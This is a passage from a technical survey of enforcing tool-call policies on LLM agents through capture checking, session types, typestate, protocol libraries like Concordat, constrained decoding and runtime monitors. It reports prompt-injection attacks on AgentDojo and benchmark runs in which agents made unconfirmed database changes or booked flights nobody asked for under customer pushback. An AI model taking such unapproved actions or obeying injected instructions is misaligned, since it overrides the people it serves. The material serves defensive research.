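On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets failed to compile at first, depending on the model and the domain. The agent usually fixed these in one or two attempts, and each compilation took less than a second. Many of the errors were unrelated to safety. For instance, models wrote prices with dollar signs in Scala strings where a dollar sign introduces a variable, so the compiler treated the prices as code.

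So writing Scala does little harm to these models' performance. The τ²-bench runs don't measure how protecting data affects performance, however, because none of the airline and retail methods returns a `Classified` value. A program can also compile and still do the wrong thing. The retail method for returning items takes the payment method as a plain string, so the compiler accepts a program that refunds to the wrong account and breaks rule (c). TACIT isn't meant to catch actions that are wrong but permitted.

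### CaMeL tracks data while the program runs

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also has the model write a program, but it checks the flow of data at run time. A planning model writes the whole program before the agent reads any data. A second model, without tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An instruction hidden in that text can't change the program because the planner never reads the text. A custom interpreter then runs the program, records where each value came from and uses these records to check every tool call.

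With `share`, such an interpreter would look up the customer, read the order, mark the address as order data and refuse the email. TACIT would refuse the program before the lookup. The interpreter's later check can use facts that a compiler doesn't have, such as whether this partner is an approved courier. But it can stop a program halfway, perhaps after the refund is paid but before the customer is told.

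The two approaches put different limits on what a model can write. CaMeL's interpreter accepts a subset of Python in which programs can't define their own functions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that even this subset is hard to analyse in advance, because Python determines types at run time and exceptions can redirect a program. Odersky and colleagues add that a precise analysis would take a great deal of computation if programs could pass functions to other functions. It would have to work out which function can reach which call, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Capture sets avoid this problem because each function's type lists what the function holds, so the compiler can check one function at a time.

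A TACIT agent sees the output of each snippet before it writes the next, so it can change its plan, but an injection in unprotected data can also change the plan. The types then limit only what the new plan can do. CaMeL protects the plan itself, but it has to fix the plan in advance. Neither system consistently has higher task success on AgentDojo.

*SPA* (2026) combines CaMeL's plan-first design with a static check. The model writes its plan in a small JSON-based language, and a checker tracks secrecy and trustworthiness labels through the plan before it runs. To keep the check decidable, the language doesn't allow arbitrary computation in conditions or tool arguments. A SPA plan would therefore need a tool to calculate a refund from three prices and a discount, which a Scala program can do itself.

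### Checking code that doesn't exist yet

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and their conversations, argues for run-time tracking because agent-written code appears only while the agent runs. It compares this to `eval` in JavaScript, which runs a string as code and so prevents analysis in advance. The calculus tracks data at run time and has a proof of noninterference, meaning that changing a secret doesn't change what an outsider can observe. Because model outputs are random, the theorem is about probabilities. Like TACIT's guarantee, it doesn't cover leaks through termination.

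The argument rules out checking the whole system once in advance, but the harness can still run the compiler on each new piece of code. TACIT does this for snippets. LACUNA, from the same research group, makes it part of the language. When a program reaches the expression `agent[T](task)`, a model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks that the code has type T as if a programmer had written it there. The new code may contain further `agent` calls. These calls help with wrapped data. In TACIT, the main model has to write the function for `map` without seeing the data. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model, which sees the data before writing code, and the compiler checks that this code is also pure.

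On AgentDojo, eight of 1,898 attacks on LACUNA succeeded. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler enforces the permissions a developer grants but can't determine whether they are too broad. They also explain that it won't stop an attacker who steers the model into misusing a permission the task needs.

In ELBA, a Haskell system by Zhou and colleagues, the compiler uses types to guarantee only that the agent's program can't bypass a library called LIO, which tracks the data at run time. Once the program has read an untrusted web page, LIO treats everything the program does next as influenced by that page and raises an error if the program tries a protected action.

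Zhou and colleagues tested this more severely than Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT. Their four models already resisted every standard AgentDojo attack in the Slack domain, so they simulated a model that always follows injected instructions by replacing a sub-agent's entire prompt with the attacker's instructions whenever it read injected text. With the policies on, all 735 attacks failed for every model, compared with between 425 and 621 when the policies were off. The result shows that the protection doesn't depend on the model resisting them, though the policies also blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

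Types can control where data comes from as well as where it goes. Zhou and colleagues' bibliography agent uses types that accept only entries from the DBLP database. When they ran it on 100 topics, none of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

### From permissions to order

TACIT restricts what a program can reach and where data can flow, but not the order of its actions, because a capture set doesn't record order or repetition. For example, a function that issues one refund and a function that issues two both have the capture set {refund}.

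Some rules about order can be restated as rules about access. For rule (a), the library could make `lookup` the only source of `Customer` values and have the other tools require one:

```scala
def lookup(email: String): Customer
def readOrder(c: Customer, id: String): Classified[Order]
```

Safe mode prevents the agent from forging a `Customer`, so a program can't read an order unless a lookup came first. Rule (b), which allows a refund only immediately after the customer confirms, is harder. Suppose `confirm` runs a block only if the customer says yes, and passes it the capability to issue a refund:

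```scala
confirm("Refund 60?") { refund =>
  readOrder(customer, "W1043")
  refund(60)
  refund(60)
}
```

The capability can't leave the block, so code can't reuse the user's approval from an earlier turn. But a program that reads another order after the approval and then pays twice still compiles. The library could catch the second payment at run time by disabling `refund` after one use. To catch it at compile time, Scala would need linear types, whose values a program must use exactly once. Zhou and colleagues mention them as a possible extension for one-shot authorizations.

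Trace effects, which list requests in order, also can't guarantee by themselves that agent-written code stays within its permissions. In ETAS, an effect-typed language for agents, the rule `Approval.request >> Repo.apply` requires approval before the first change to a repository and then permits any number of changes. Tan and colleagues check consent for each change at run time.

Even with a linear refund capability, the program could read another order between the confirmation and the payment. The conversation's type has to change with each call to require that payment immediately follow confirmation. Reading an order would change the type from Confirmed back to Known.

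## How do session types and typestate fix the order of tool calls?

A session type describes a conversation, and it changes with every message. A session is a series of messages between two parties over a private channel, and its type lists the messages still to come. Each message uses up the first part of the type, and the rest describes what may follow. Honda (1993), in *Types for Dyadic Interaction*, introduced types for sending, receiving, sequencing and choosing between two alternatives. The version that Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo published in 1998, in *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming*, also has named alternatives and recursion, so it can describe conversations of any length. It has six main forms:

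| Type | What the party at this end of the channel does |
|---|---|
| !T.S | Sends a value of type T, then continues as S |
| ?T.S | Receives a value of type T, then continues as S |
| ⊕{l₁: S₁, …, lₙ: Sₙ} | Chooses a label lᵢ, sends it and continues as Sᵢ (internal choice) |
| &{l₁: S₁, …, lₙ: Sₙ} | Receives a label that the other party chose and continues as that label's type (external choice) |
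| μX.S | Continues as S, where each X stands for the whole type again (recursion) |
| end | Sends and receives nothing more |

### The refund agent's session type

For the shop, the two parties are the agent and the harness, which runs the tools and passes questions to the customer. A tool call consists of a label (the tool's name), a value for the arguments and a value or label that comes back. With the three states of the earlier machine, rules (a) and (b) give this type for the agent's end:

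```
Start     = ⊕{ lookup:  !Email. ?Customer. Known,
               confirm: !Text. &{yes: Start, no: Start},
               stop:    end }

Known     = ⊕{ lookup:  !Email. ?Customer. Known,
               read:    !OrderId. ?Order. Known,
               confirm: !Text. &{yes: Confirmed, no: Known},
               stop:    end }

Confirmed = ⊕{ lookup:  !Email. ?Customer. Known,
               read:    !OrderId. ?Order. Known,
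               confirm: !Text. &{yes: Confirmed, no: Known},
               refund:  !Payment. ?Receipt. Known,
               stop:    end }
```

The three equations are shorthand for nested μ types. The agent chooses the tool, so the tools are under ⊕. The customer chooses the answer, so `yes` and `no` are under &. The label `refund` exists only in Confirmed, which the agent can reach only through a `yes` after a lookup. After a `no`, the agent returns to Known, where it can ask again, read another order or stop. The trace effects in ETAS recorded that a program had asked but not what the customer answered. In the session type, the answer is a label, so it determines the type of everything that follows.

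The harness holds the other end of the channel, and the type of that end is the dual of the agent's type. To form the dual, swap ! with ? and ⊕ with &, and leave the types of the values alone:

```
dual(Known) = &{ lookup:  ?Email. !Customer. dual(Known),
                 read:    ?OrderId. !Order. dual(Known),
                 confirm: ?Text. ⊕{yes: dual(Confirmed), no: dual(Known)},
                 stop:    end }
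```

Whenever the agent sends, the harness receives, and whenever one side chooses, the other is ready for every choice.

Duality alone does not stop a program from taking the same step twice. If two threads in the agent's program share its end of the channel when the customer says yes, the end has type Confirmed in both threads and each issues a refund, although the harness's side of the protocol allows only one. Session type systems therefore make channel ends linear, so only one part of a program holds an end at any moment, and it performs each step exactly once.

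"Exactly once" also means a program can't abandon a conversation halfway, because it may finish only when its channel's type has reached `end`. If the shop's type had no `stop` label while a support case was open, a program that finished without closing the case would fail the check. This covers the safety half of rule (e), but not the liveness half.

A program can pass its end of a session to another program, which Honda and colleagues call delegation. In their example, a file server accepts a client's connection and passes the session to a worker. The client's program doesn't need to change, and the server can't use the session afterwards. A refund agent could likewise hand a conversation in the state Confirmed to a second agent, and only the second agent could then pay.

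### Checking a client

The judgement Γ ⊢ P ▷ k : S means that program P, given the types of the variables in Γ, uses the channel end k as S prescribes. There is one rule for each form of type:

| Program | Condition | Type of k |
|---|---|---|
| send e; P | e has type T, and P uses k as S | !T.S |
| receive x; P | P uses k as S, assuming that x has type T | ?T.S |
| select lⱼ; P | P uses k as Sⱼ | ⊕{l₁: S₁, …, lₙ: Sₙ} |
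| branch {l₁: P₁, …, lₙ: Pₙ} | every Pᵢ uses k as Sᵢ | &{l₁: S₁, …, lₙ: Sₙ} |
| finished | none | end |

To check a client, the checker starts with the type Start and removes what each line uses up. This client conforms:

```

type that remains
select lookup; send email; receive c        Known
select read; send id; receive order         Known
select confirm; send "Refund 60?"           &{yes: Confirmed, no: Known}
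branch
  yes: select refund; send payment;
       receive receipt                      Known
       select stop                          end
  no:  select stop                          end
```

Small changes make it fail:

| Change | Why the checker rejects it |
|---|---|
| The `no` branch selects `refund` | The type there is Known, which has no label `refund` |
| The `yes` branch reads another order before the refund | Reading returns the type to Known |
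| The `yes` branch pays twice | The first refund returns the type to Known |
| The program has no `no` branch | The rule for & requires a program for every label |

TACIT's capture checking accepted a program that read another order after the approval and then paid twice. Session types also have limits, because they check the sequence and types of messages but not whether the amounts match. A client that asks about a payment of 60 and then pays 600 passes the check, since both amounts fit the type Payment.

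This check works only in a language with linear channels, and the languages that agents usually write don't have them. FreeST, a functional language, does. *The types of dyadic interaction* (Costa, Mordido and colleagues, 2026) describes it as communicating only by messages.

### Why the conversation follows the type

The guarantee rests on two theorems from the 1998 paper, which Vasconcelos and Yoshida (2006) proved in full. One is subject reduction, or preservation: a well-typed system stays well typed after every step. Suppose the agent's end has type !T.S and the harness's end has the dual type, ?T.dual(S). After the message passes, the agent's end has type S and the harness's end has type dual(S), so the ends are still dual. If the agent selects a label instead, both ends move to their types under that label, which are also dual. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

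The other theorem, type safety, is that a well-typed program never reaches a communication error. Duality rules out one kind of error, in which two programs meet on a channel with incompatible actions, such as both trying to send. Linearity rules out the other, in which three or more programs try to use the channel at once. If the agent's program and the harness both pass the check, every refund in a run comes immediately after a `yes`.

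The proof is easy to get wrong. Vasconcelos and Yoshida report that some published systems failed to satisfy the basic theorems, and they give a counterexample in which a program holds one end of a channel and receives the other end in a message. Both ends then have the same name, so a single type has to describe two opposite roles. The solution, from Gay and Hole's *Types and Subtypes for Correct Communication in Client-Server Systems* (2003), is to give the two ends different names and require their types to be dual. The corrected system rightly accepts the program, because the program never sends a wrong message. However, type safety doesn't exclude such deadlocks as the one that follows, in which the program waits forever for a message that it was going to send itself.

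### Replacing an agent or a tool server

Exact duality is too strict for software that people update. Gay and Hole's example is a mathematics server that offers addition and the sine of an integer. Its replacement also offers subtraction and cosine, and accepts any real number for the sine. Old clients would work with the new server, but their types are no longer dual, so a checker that required duality would reject them.

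Session subtyping relaxes the requirement. A program may offer more labels than the other side will use, and it may select from fewer labels than the other side offers. It may also accept a wider type of value than it will receive. Horne and Padovani (2023), in *A logical account of subtyping for session types*, describe the two cases as a more accommodating server and a less demanding client. For the shop, this determines which updates leave the other side working:

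| Update | Does the other side still work unchanged? |
|---|---|
| The tool server adds an `exchange` tool | Yes, because the old agent never selects it |
| The tool server drops `read` | No, because the agent may select it |
| `confirm` can also return `later` | No, because the agent has no branch for it |
| `confirm` never returns `no` | Yes, because the agent's `no` branch goes unused |
| A new agent never reads orders | Yes |
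| A new agent calls `exchange` on the old server | No |

The fourth row should worry the shop, because a tool server that always returned `yes` without asking anybody would still be compatible with the agent. Subtyping prevents programs from receiving messages they can't handle, but it doesn't check whether the messages are true.

The session-type literature has two opposite definitions of subtyping, and Gay's *Subtyping Supports Safe Session Substitution* explains why both are correct. Gay and Hole compare channels. A server that can handle three kinds of request can safely use a channel on which only two kinds will arrive, so the type with two labels is the subtype. Honda and later co-authors compare programs. A server that handles three kinds of request can replace one that handles two, so for them the type with three labels is the subtype.

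Under session subtyping, adding a tool is safe only because the old client's code never calls it. A language model, however, receives the new list of tools and may call any of them. Suppose a developer extends a refund agent with a tool `instant_refund` that skips the approval. Session subtyping accepts the tool as a harmless extra label, but Sikaroudi's Concordat library, which builds an agent's protocol from a Python class, rejects it. When a developer defines a subclass, Concordat explores its possible runs and removes from each run the actions that the parent class lacks. The remaining actions must form a legal run of the parent, and the subclass may enter one of the parent's states only when the parent could be in that state too. `instant_refund` leads to the state `refunded` without the parent's identity check, proposal and approval, so the definition fails.

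Concordat lets a subclass drop some of its parent's tools, which session subtyping would forbid. This seems sensible when the client is a model, because a model can look for another way when a tool is missing, while a compiled client would fail.

### Typestate

Most tool libraries consist of objects with methods. Typestate, like session types, restricts the order in which a program can call them. Strom and Yemini (1986), in *Typestate*, distinguish the operations that an object's type ever permits from the subset permitted in a particular context. For example, a program can open, read and close a file, but it can't read the file before opening it. The compiler tracks each variable's state through the program text and rejects operations that the state doesn't permit.

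This tracking would fail if two variables referred to the same object, because a call through one would also change the state of the object the other refers to. This is the same problem as with the two threads. Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* describes the secure programming language in which typestate checking began. That language took pointer variables out of the programmer's direct control to avoid this problem.

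Mungo, a checker for Java, connects typestate with session types. In Kouzapas, Dardha and colleagues (2016)'s account of it, *Typechecking Protocols with Mungo and StMungo*, a programmer writes a state machine in a separate file and attaches it to a class. The refund agent's state Known would look like this:

```
Known = {Customer lookup(Email): Known,
         Order read(OrderId): Known,
         Answer confirm(Text): <YES: Confirmed, NO: Known>,
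         void stop(): end}
```

This expresses the session type in Java, representing the channel endpoint as an object. The program makes an internal choice by calling a method. For an external choice, the method returns one of a fixed set of values, and the program handles each in a `switch` statement. Mungo infers which sequences of calls the program can make on the object and checks that they form a subtype of the declared protocol. It also requires linear use, so it reports an error if the program passes the object to a method and then uses the old variable again.

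The 2016 version doesn't handle exceptions soundly, because it assumes that no call throws one. This is a serious gap for tool calls. A payment service may time out after the money has moved, and the program would then continue in a state that the checker doesn't cover. A protocol for real tools would have to list failure as a possible result and specify the state that follows.

### One conversation or one program

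Trace effects also put actions in order, but they describe everything one program does, with any party, and have only one kind of choice. The effect of `settle`, l ; r ; c ; (f | ε), doesn't show who decides whether f happens, the program or the customer. A session type describes one channel and each party's part in it, and it distinguishes the program's choices from the customer's. Rule (b) depends on this distinction.

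Trace effects have the advantage when a program communicates with several parties. Honda and colleagues' main example is a cash machine that holds one session with the customer and another with the bank, each with its own type. After a withdrawal request, the customer's session continues with either `dispense` or `overdraft`, and the bank's with either `success` or `failure`. Neither type connects the two outcomes, so a machine that paid out after the bank had reported a failure would conform to both. A trace effect that recorded the bank's answer as an event could exclude this, because it would cover both sessions in one sequence.

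The shop would have the same gap if the agent talked to the customer over one channel and to the payment tool over another. The refund type above avoids this gap by putting the question and the payment in one session with the harness. Multiparty session types, which describe several participants in one protocol, are another way to avoid it.

### The end that nobody can check

Preservation holds only if the programs at both ends of the channel are well typed. Kouzapas and colleagues used Mungo to check an email client and then connected it to Gmail's server. They checked only the client, so they had to assume that the server followed the published mail standard, which is a reasonable assumption for a mail server.

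Session types assume that both ends of a channel have been checked, which is a poor assumption for a language model because no checker can examine it. In the state Known, the model can still request a refund because a customer insisted or because a note in an order contained an instruction to do so. The preservation argument then fails at its first step, since it needs the two ends to have dual types and the agent's end has no type. A checker can still treat a program that the model writes as the client, but when the model makes single calls, the harness has to compare each one with the labels that its own type offers at that moment.

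## How can a protocol bind a model that cannot be type-checked?

*Gradual Session Types* (Igarashi, Thiemann and colleagues, 2018) shows how a session type can still be useful when a checker has approved only one side of the conversation. In the paper's example, two programmers, Sy and Rob, build services that communicate. Sy's language has session types, but Rob's has no static types, so no checker can confirm in advance that Rob's program follows the protocol.

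Their language, Gradual GV, adds a type for channels whose protocol the checker doesn't know. Where a channel passes between typed and untyped code, the compiler inserts a cast, a run-time test labelled with its place in the program. If Rob's server waits for a second number when the protocol requires it to send the result, the cast fails, and its label helps the programmers find the mistake. Igarashi and colleagues proved that whenever a cast between more and less precisely typed code fails, the less precisely typed code is at fault.

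In an agent, the harness plays Sy's role and the model plays Rob's. If the model requests a refund in the state Known, the test on the incoming call fails and the payment code never runs.

Untyped code can also use a channel twice or abandon it. Gradual GV keeps the channel in a memory cell that the first use empties, so a second use fails. If a program abandons an open channel, the garbage collector reports an error. A model holds no channel, but it can request two refunds in one response, each legal when the response began. The harness can prevent the double payment by handling one call at a time and updating the state in between, so the second request fails because the state is now Known.

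### What a check can establish in advance

Before any conversation starts, a checker can verify that the harness has code for every call it offers and that no legal sequence leads to a dead end. If the harness is correct, no illegal call reaches a tool. These guarantees hold for any model, even one an attacker controls, because they don't depend on what the model sends.

These guarantees don't ensure that the model succeeds at its task. It may look up the same customer forty times, ask a confusing question or give up. Gradual GV also doesn't prevent deadlock, where each side waits for the other. Igarashi and colleagues left deadlock prevention for future work.

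### Concordat's protocols

Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, applies this division of labour to agents. A protocol is a tuple

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

where S contains the states and A the actions, both finite in number. A session starts in s₀ and ends in one of the final states F, and δ describes the transitions. For a state s and an action a, δ(s, a) is the set of states that may follow. It can contain several states because the next one may depend on a tool's result or a person's answer. Concordat accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

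| Condition | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| F is not empty | The protocol has no ending |
| Final states allow no actions | The agent can act after the end |
| Every defined δ(s, a) contains a state | A tool leads nowhere |
| Every state is reachable from s₀ | A misspelt name has cut a state off |
| Every state can reach a state in F | The agent can get stuck |

Suppose the shop adds a state called Flagged for suspected fraud. In this state the agent may only read orders, and doing so keeps it in Flagged. The last condition fails, and Concordat names the state in its error message. But the condition guarantees only that a way out exists. If the only way out requires the customer to say yes, and the customer always says no, the conversation can go on forever.

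Developers don't write the tuple themselves. They write a Python class whose methods are the tools, and they mark each method with the state in which it is legal and the states it leads to. Concordat derives the protocol when Python defines the class. Sikaroudi's example is a refund agent:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | `verify_identity` | `verified` or `denied` |
| `verified` | `propose_refund` | `awaiting_approval` |
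| `awaiting_approval` | `approve_refund` (human only) | `refunded` or `denied` |

The final states are `refunded` and `denied`. If code calls a method in the wrong state, Concordat raises an error before running the method.

### Why FastRefundAgent fails

A company might write one compliant refund agent and let other teams extend it through subclasses. To find subclasses that bypass the parent's protocol, Concordat explores pairs (q, K), where q is the subclass's state and K is the set of states the parent could be in after the same actions. An action the parent defines updates K according to the parent's protocol, and one that the subclass adds leaves K unchanged. Whenever the subclass enters a state that the parent also has, that state must be in K, and K then becomes the set containing only that state.

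The table compares FastRefundAgent, the subclass with the `instant_refund` shortcut, with one that inserts a fraud check called `screen` between verification and proposal:

| Subclass | Action | q | K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRefundAgent | `instant_refund` | `refunded` | {`start`} | rejected, since `refunded` is not in K |
| With fraud check | `verify_identity` | `verified` | {`verified`} | continue |
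| | `screen` | `screened` | {`verified`} | continue |
| | `propose_refund` | `awaiting_approval` | {`awaiting_approval`} | continue |

For FastRefundAgent, Concordat reports both the shortcut and the route that the parent requires. A subclass must also end only in the parent's final states, and any step that only a human may take in the parent must remain human-only in the subclass.

The check compares the names of states and actions, not what the methods do. A subclass could add a tool `goodwill_credit` that is legal in `start`, pays the customer 50 and leaves the agent in `start`. The new action doesn't change K, and `start` is in K, so Concordat would accept the subclass even though the tool pays the customer without verification or approval. An effect type would reveal the payment, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of check.

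### People and budgets

The model can request `approve_refund`, but a function that the application supplies determines the outcome, typically by prompting a person. Approval and rejection are separate transitions, so the model can't turn one into the other.

This protects the shop only if the surrounding software can't skip the step. *llmcontract*, a Python library that checks an agent's calls against a protocol in session-type notation, originally let that software skip it. A reader of the developer's forum post, *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, pointed out that the program running the agent had to report the user's approval itself, so it could fail to wait for it. The library also kept the protocol's state in an ordinary Python object, which would be lost when a run resumed after a pause for approval. The library now saves the state with the conversation and can pause the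 agent automatically when the protocol requires a person.

Concordat also gives each agent a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. An agent that hands work to another splits its budget with it, so they can't both use the same tokens. For example, an agent with 50,000 tokens that gives away 20,000 keeps 30,000. An early version accepted negative amounts, so the same agent could give away minus 20,000 tokens and end up with 70,000. Sikaroudi has since fixed this. Concordat enforces budgets only at run time, though some session types track resource use in advance. A budget guarantees that a run ends, which the protocol alone does not, but the run may end while the customer is still waiting.

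### Withholding a tool

Concordat hides the tools that are illegal in the current state. It also switches off parallel tool calls, so the state is up to date before every call. A model can still name a tool it wasn't offered, in which case Concordat returns an error without running anything.

Changing the tool list can confuse the model. In Sikaroudi's first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and Concordat now ends each tool result with a list of the legal next actions.

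Manus, the developer of a general-purpose agent, recommends against removing tools during a task for the same reason, and also because it raises costs. Providers store the processed beginning of a prompt to reuse on the next turn. Tool definitions are near the beginning, so changing them forces the provider to process everything after them again. Manus therefore keeps all the definitions in place and uses a state machine to prevent the model from choosing certain tools as it writes. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a similar setting for outside developers, `allowed_tools`, which restricts the model to a subset of an unchanged list. If Concordat used this setting, it would keep its guarantee and avoid most of the objection.

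Some systems choose which tools to show based on known facts rather than states. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes each tool by the facts it requires and produces, and *ToolMenuBench* (2026) tests menus that show a tool only when its required facts are known. This works for rule (a), since reading an order requires a known customer. It doesn't work for rule (b) if facts only accumulate, because the customer's yes would remain known after the agent had moved on to another order. *ToolMenuBench* also notes that a tool the agent can call may still be irrelevant or premature.

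### Customers who push back

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, where a rule requires the agent to get an explicit yes before making any change. The language models that play the customers usually agree readily, so Sikaroudi instructed them to resist the first request for confirmation, for example by telling the agent to "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again. An agent that asked twice could therefore complete every task without breaking the rule.

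The standard agent had all the tools and the policy in its prompt. The Concordat agent had a protocol with two states, chatting and confirmed. A customer message that contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah" set the state to confirmed, and any other customer message set it to chatting. Tools that changed the database were available only in the confirmed state.

| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes |
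|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 | 50 |
| | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 | 26 |
| | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

In one task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and refused to confirm. The standard agent with gpt-4.1 made a new booking nobody had asked for, later changed the original one and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, got one and made the single correct change.

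The benchmark missed most of these violations. In the first of the three Haiku runs under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and τ-bench gave full marks to eight of them because the database ended up as expected. When customers were cooperative, the same agent made every change directly after a yes. A developer who tested only with cooperative customers and looked only at final scores would have concluded that the prompt was enough.

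Concordat's zero violations were guaranteed, because it decided when to offer the tools using the same test for a yes that Sikaroudi used to count violations. The test is also crude, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button for real deployments. The standard agent's results are solid evidence that a gate is needed. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the agent's flagged changes, and in 47 the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing. In the other two, both from the same task, the customer had said "go ahead" without a yes. For gpt-4.1, a difference as large as 13 to 0 would arise by chance about once in 10,000 experiments. The calculation for Haiku gives a far smaller probability, but it treats repeated runs of the same tasks as independent.

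The airline protocol is also looser than the shop's rule (b). Only a customer message changes the protocol's state, so after one yes the agent could make several changes before the customer spoke again. The protocol would not block a second refund, and the count of violations would not include it.

It is uncertain whether Concordat lowers task success. With Haiku, 13 runs passed only with the standard agent and six passed only with Concordat. If Concordat had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 17% of the time. In 11 of the 13 runs, the Concordat agent handed the customer over to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent broke the rule and made the change.

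Sikaroudi then added instructions to ask again after pushback, rather than treat it as consent or a reason to transfer the customer. With gpt-4.1 and the new instructions, nine tasks passed only with Concordat and seven only with the standard agent. Because the model and the instructions changed together, this result doesn't show that the instructions solved the problem. Fifty tasks from one airline are also too few to rule out a small drop in the pass rate.

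A stronger model may still need the gate. *llmcontract*'s developer ran 60 simulated flight bookings and found violation rates of 15% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. These figures are rough, with only 20 runs per model. In the developer's separate test of agents that control a web browser, however, the larger models took more shortcuts.

### Masking individual tokens

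Withholding a tool restricts which call the model can make. Constrained decoding applies the same idea to each token, the small unit of text that a model generates at one step. The model assigns a probability P to every token in its vocabulary. If Vₛ is the set of tokens that the rule allows in state s, the decoder samples from

P′(a) = P(a) / Σ P(b), summed over all b in Vₛ

and gives every token outside Vₛ the probability zero.

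Suppose each tool name is one token and, in the state Known, the model assigns probability 0.60 to `refund`, 0.30 to `confirm`, 0.08 to `read` and 0.02 to `lookup`. The mask removes `refund`, and dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.40 gives 0.75 for `confirm`, 0.20 for `read` and 0.05 for `lookup`. The model can no longer request the refund and will probably ask for confirmation, but only because `confirm` already had the second-highest probability.

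Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, used such masks to make tool calls well formed. Their system, ToolDec, turns each tool's documentation into a finite-state machine that allows only existing tool names, valid parameter names and values of the right form. Without ToolDec, Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, made syntax errors in over 90% of its attempts with some unfamiliar tools and solved none of the tasks. With ToolDec, it made no syntax errors and solved up to 52%. Current models need this help less often, and the large providers now offer a similar guarantee. ToolDec's machine controls the form of a call, but to enforce rule (b) it would also have to store the customer's answer from an earlier turn.

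### Constraining code by its types

For an agent that writes programs, the mask can enforce a type system. An ordinary type checker only checks finished programs, so the decoder needs a completion engine, which determines whether an unfinished program can still become a valid one. An unfinished program s can become a valid program in a language L if there is some continuation t such that s followed by t is in L.

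*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) describes such an engine for part of TypeScript. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. A closing bracket would be correct syntax but a type error. The engine searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()` and allows the model to continue that way. To save time, it checks only the token the model has sampled and samples another if that one fails. In one test, the first token passed 99.4% of the time.

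Across six open models, the constraint more than halved compilation errors when the models wrote new code or translated existing code. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% for new code and 5.0% for translations, while the median time per task rose by roughly 40% to 50%. The same method could in principle stop a program from continuing with `refund` in the branch where the customer says no, but it would need a completion engine for a language with session types.

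Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later cast doubt on the gain in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They ran the same constraint on the same six models, ten times at each of three temperatures (settings for how random the output is). The models nearly always wrote more correct programs without the constraint. At the lowest temperature, the best of them, Qwen2.5 32B, solved 82.3% of one benchmark without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

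Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to the engine rejecting valid programs. For example, it doesn't support calls to functions that the program defines further down. When a model starts to write such a call, the engine forces it into text it would rarely produce, and it may then keep generating text until it runs out of time or tokens. Mündler and colleagues had also noticed programs that never ended after a correction. In a separate experiment with syntax rules, Biagiola and colleagues found that a constraint that accepted every valid program improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete versions cut performance by as much as 97%.

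This explanation is convincing, and it also applies to protocols. When the protocol is a small finite-state machine, a harness can list the legal tools exactly, so the list never omits a call that the protocol permits. But the protocol itself may omit a sequence that a customer legitimately needs, and the model must then choose among poor alternatives.

### What closed models allow

A developer can apply a mask only with access to the model's probabilities. Both ToolDec and the engine by Mündler and colleagues need this access, but commercial services generally return only the chosen tokens. Developers who use those services depend on whatever constraints the provider applies.

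Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes a service that compiles the schemas of up to 20 strict tools per request into a grammar and uses it to mask the model's output. Schemas can't be recursive or set a minimum or maximum for a number, and changing the set of tools invalidates the stored grammar. The grammar's state also resets between sections of the output, so it can't carry a protocol from one call to the next. The harness has to track the protocol's state and send a new request that fits it. OpenAI accepts custom grammars for tools that take free text, but it may reject one that is too complex.

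Within these limits, the shop can still enforce rule (c), which allows refunds only to the original payment method. After reading the order, the harness could send a schema that permits only `card_7` as the payment method. OpenAI's guide recommends a simpler method: leave out any argument the application already knows and have ordinary code fill it in. Neither method works for the amount if the model has to calculate it from returned items and discounts. The schema can require a number, but when the call arrives, the harness has to compare that number with the one the customer approved.

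## What can a runtime monitor enforce that a static check cannot?

A runtime monitor watches a run and accepts, blocks or changes each action as it comes. It can compare a refund with the amount the customer approved, which no static check can do because both numbers exist only during the conversation. But a monitor observes only one run, up to the current call.

### Halting, suppressing and inserting

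Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run, and introduced security automata to specify them. A security automaton has states and a transition function δ. When the system attempts action a in state q, the automaton moves to δ(q, a), or halts the system before the action happens if δ(q, a) is undefined. The three-state machine for rules (a) and (b) is a security automaton, since δ(Known, refund) is undefined.

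A monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. Basin (2012) summarizes the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and no prefix of a compliant run may contain a violation.

Rule (d), that order data never leaves the company, can fail the first condition. An email leaks order data if its text would have been different for a different order. This definition compares two runs, so the calls in one run can't show whether an email leaks. A monitor that observes only calls has to enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after reading an order, which also blocks harmless emails. CaMeL's interpreter can be more precise because it also records where each value came from.

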